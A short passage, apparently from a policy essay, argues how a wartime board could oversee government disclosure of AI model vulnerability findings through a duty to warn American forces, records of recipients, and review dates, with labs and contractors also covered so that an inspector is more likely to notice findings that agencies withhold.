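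The objection applies mainly to disclosure to outsiders. A president who wants to win a war has less reason to stop an agency from warning the American forces that depend on a vulnerable model. In wartime, a board could focus on this duty to warn. It could require the test on American models, record who received the result, and set a date for reconsidering everything it had kept from the public. Agencies could still evade these rules by never submitting a finding. If the rules also covered the laboratories and contractors that do the research, an inspector would be more likely to notice, because they would have their own records of their findings.
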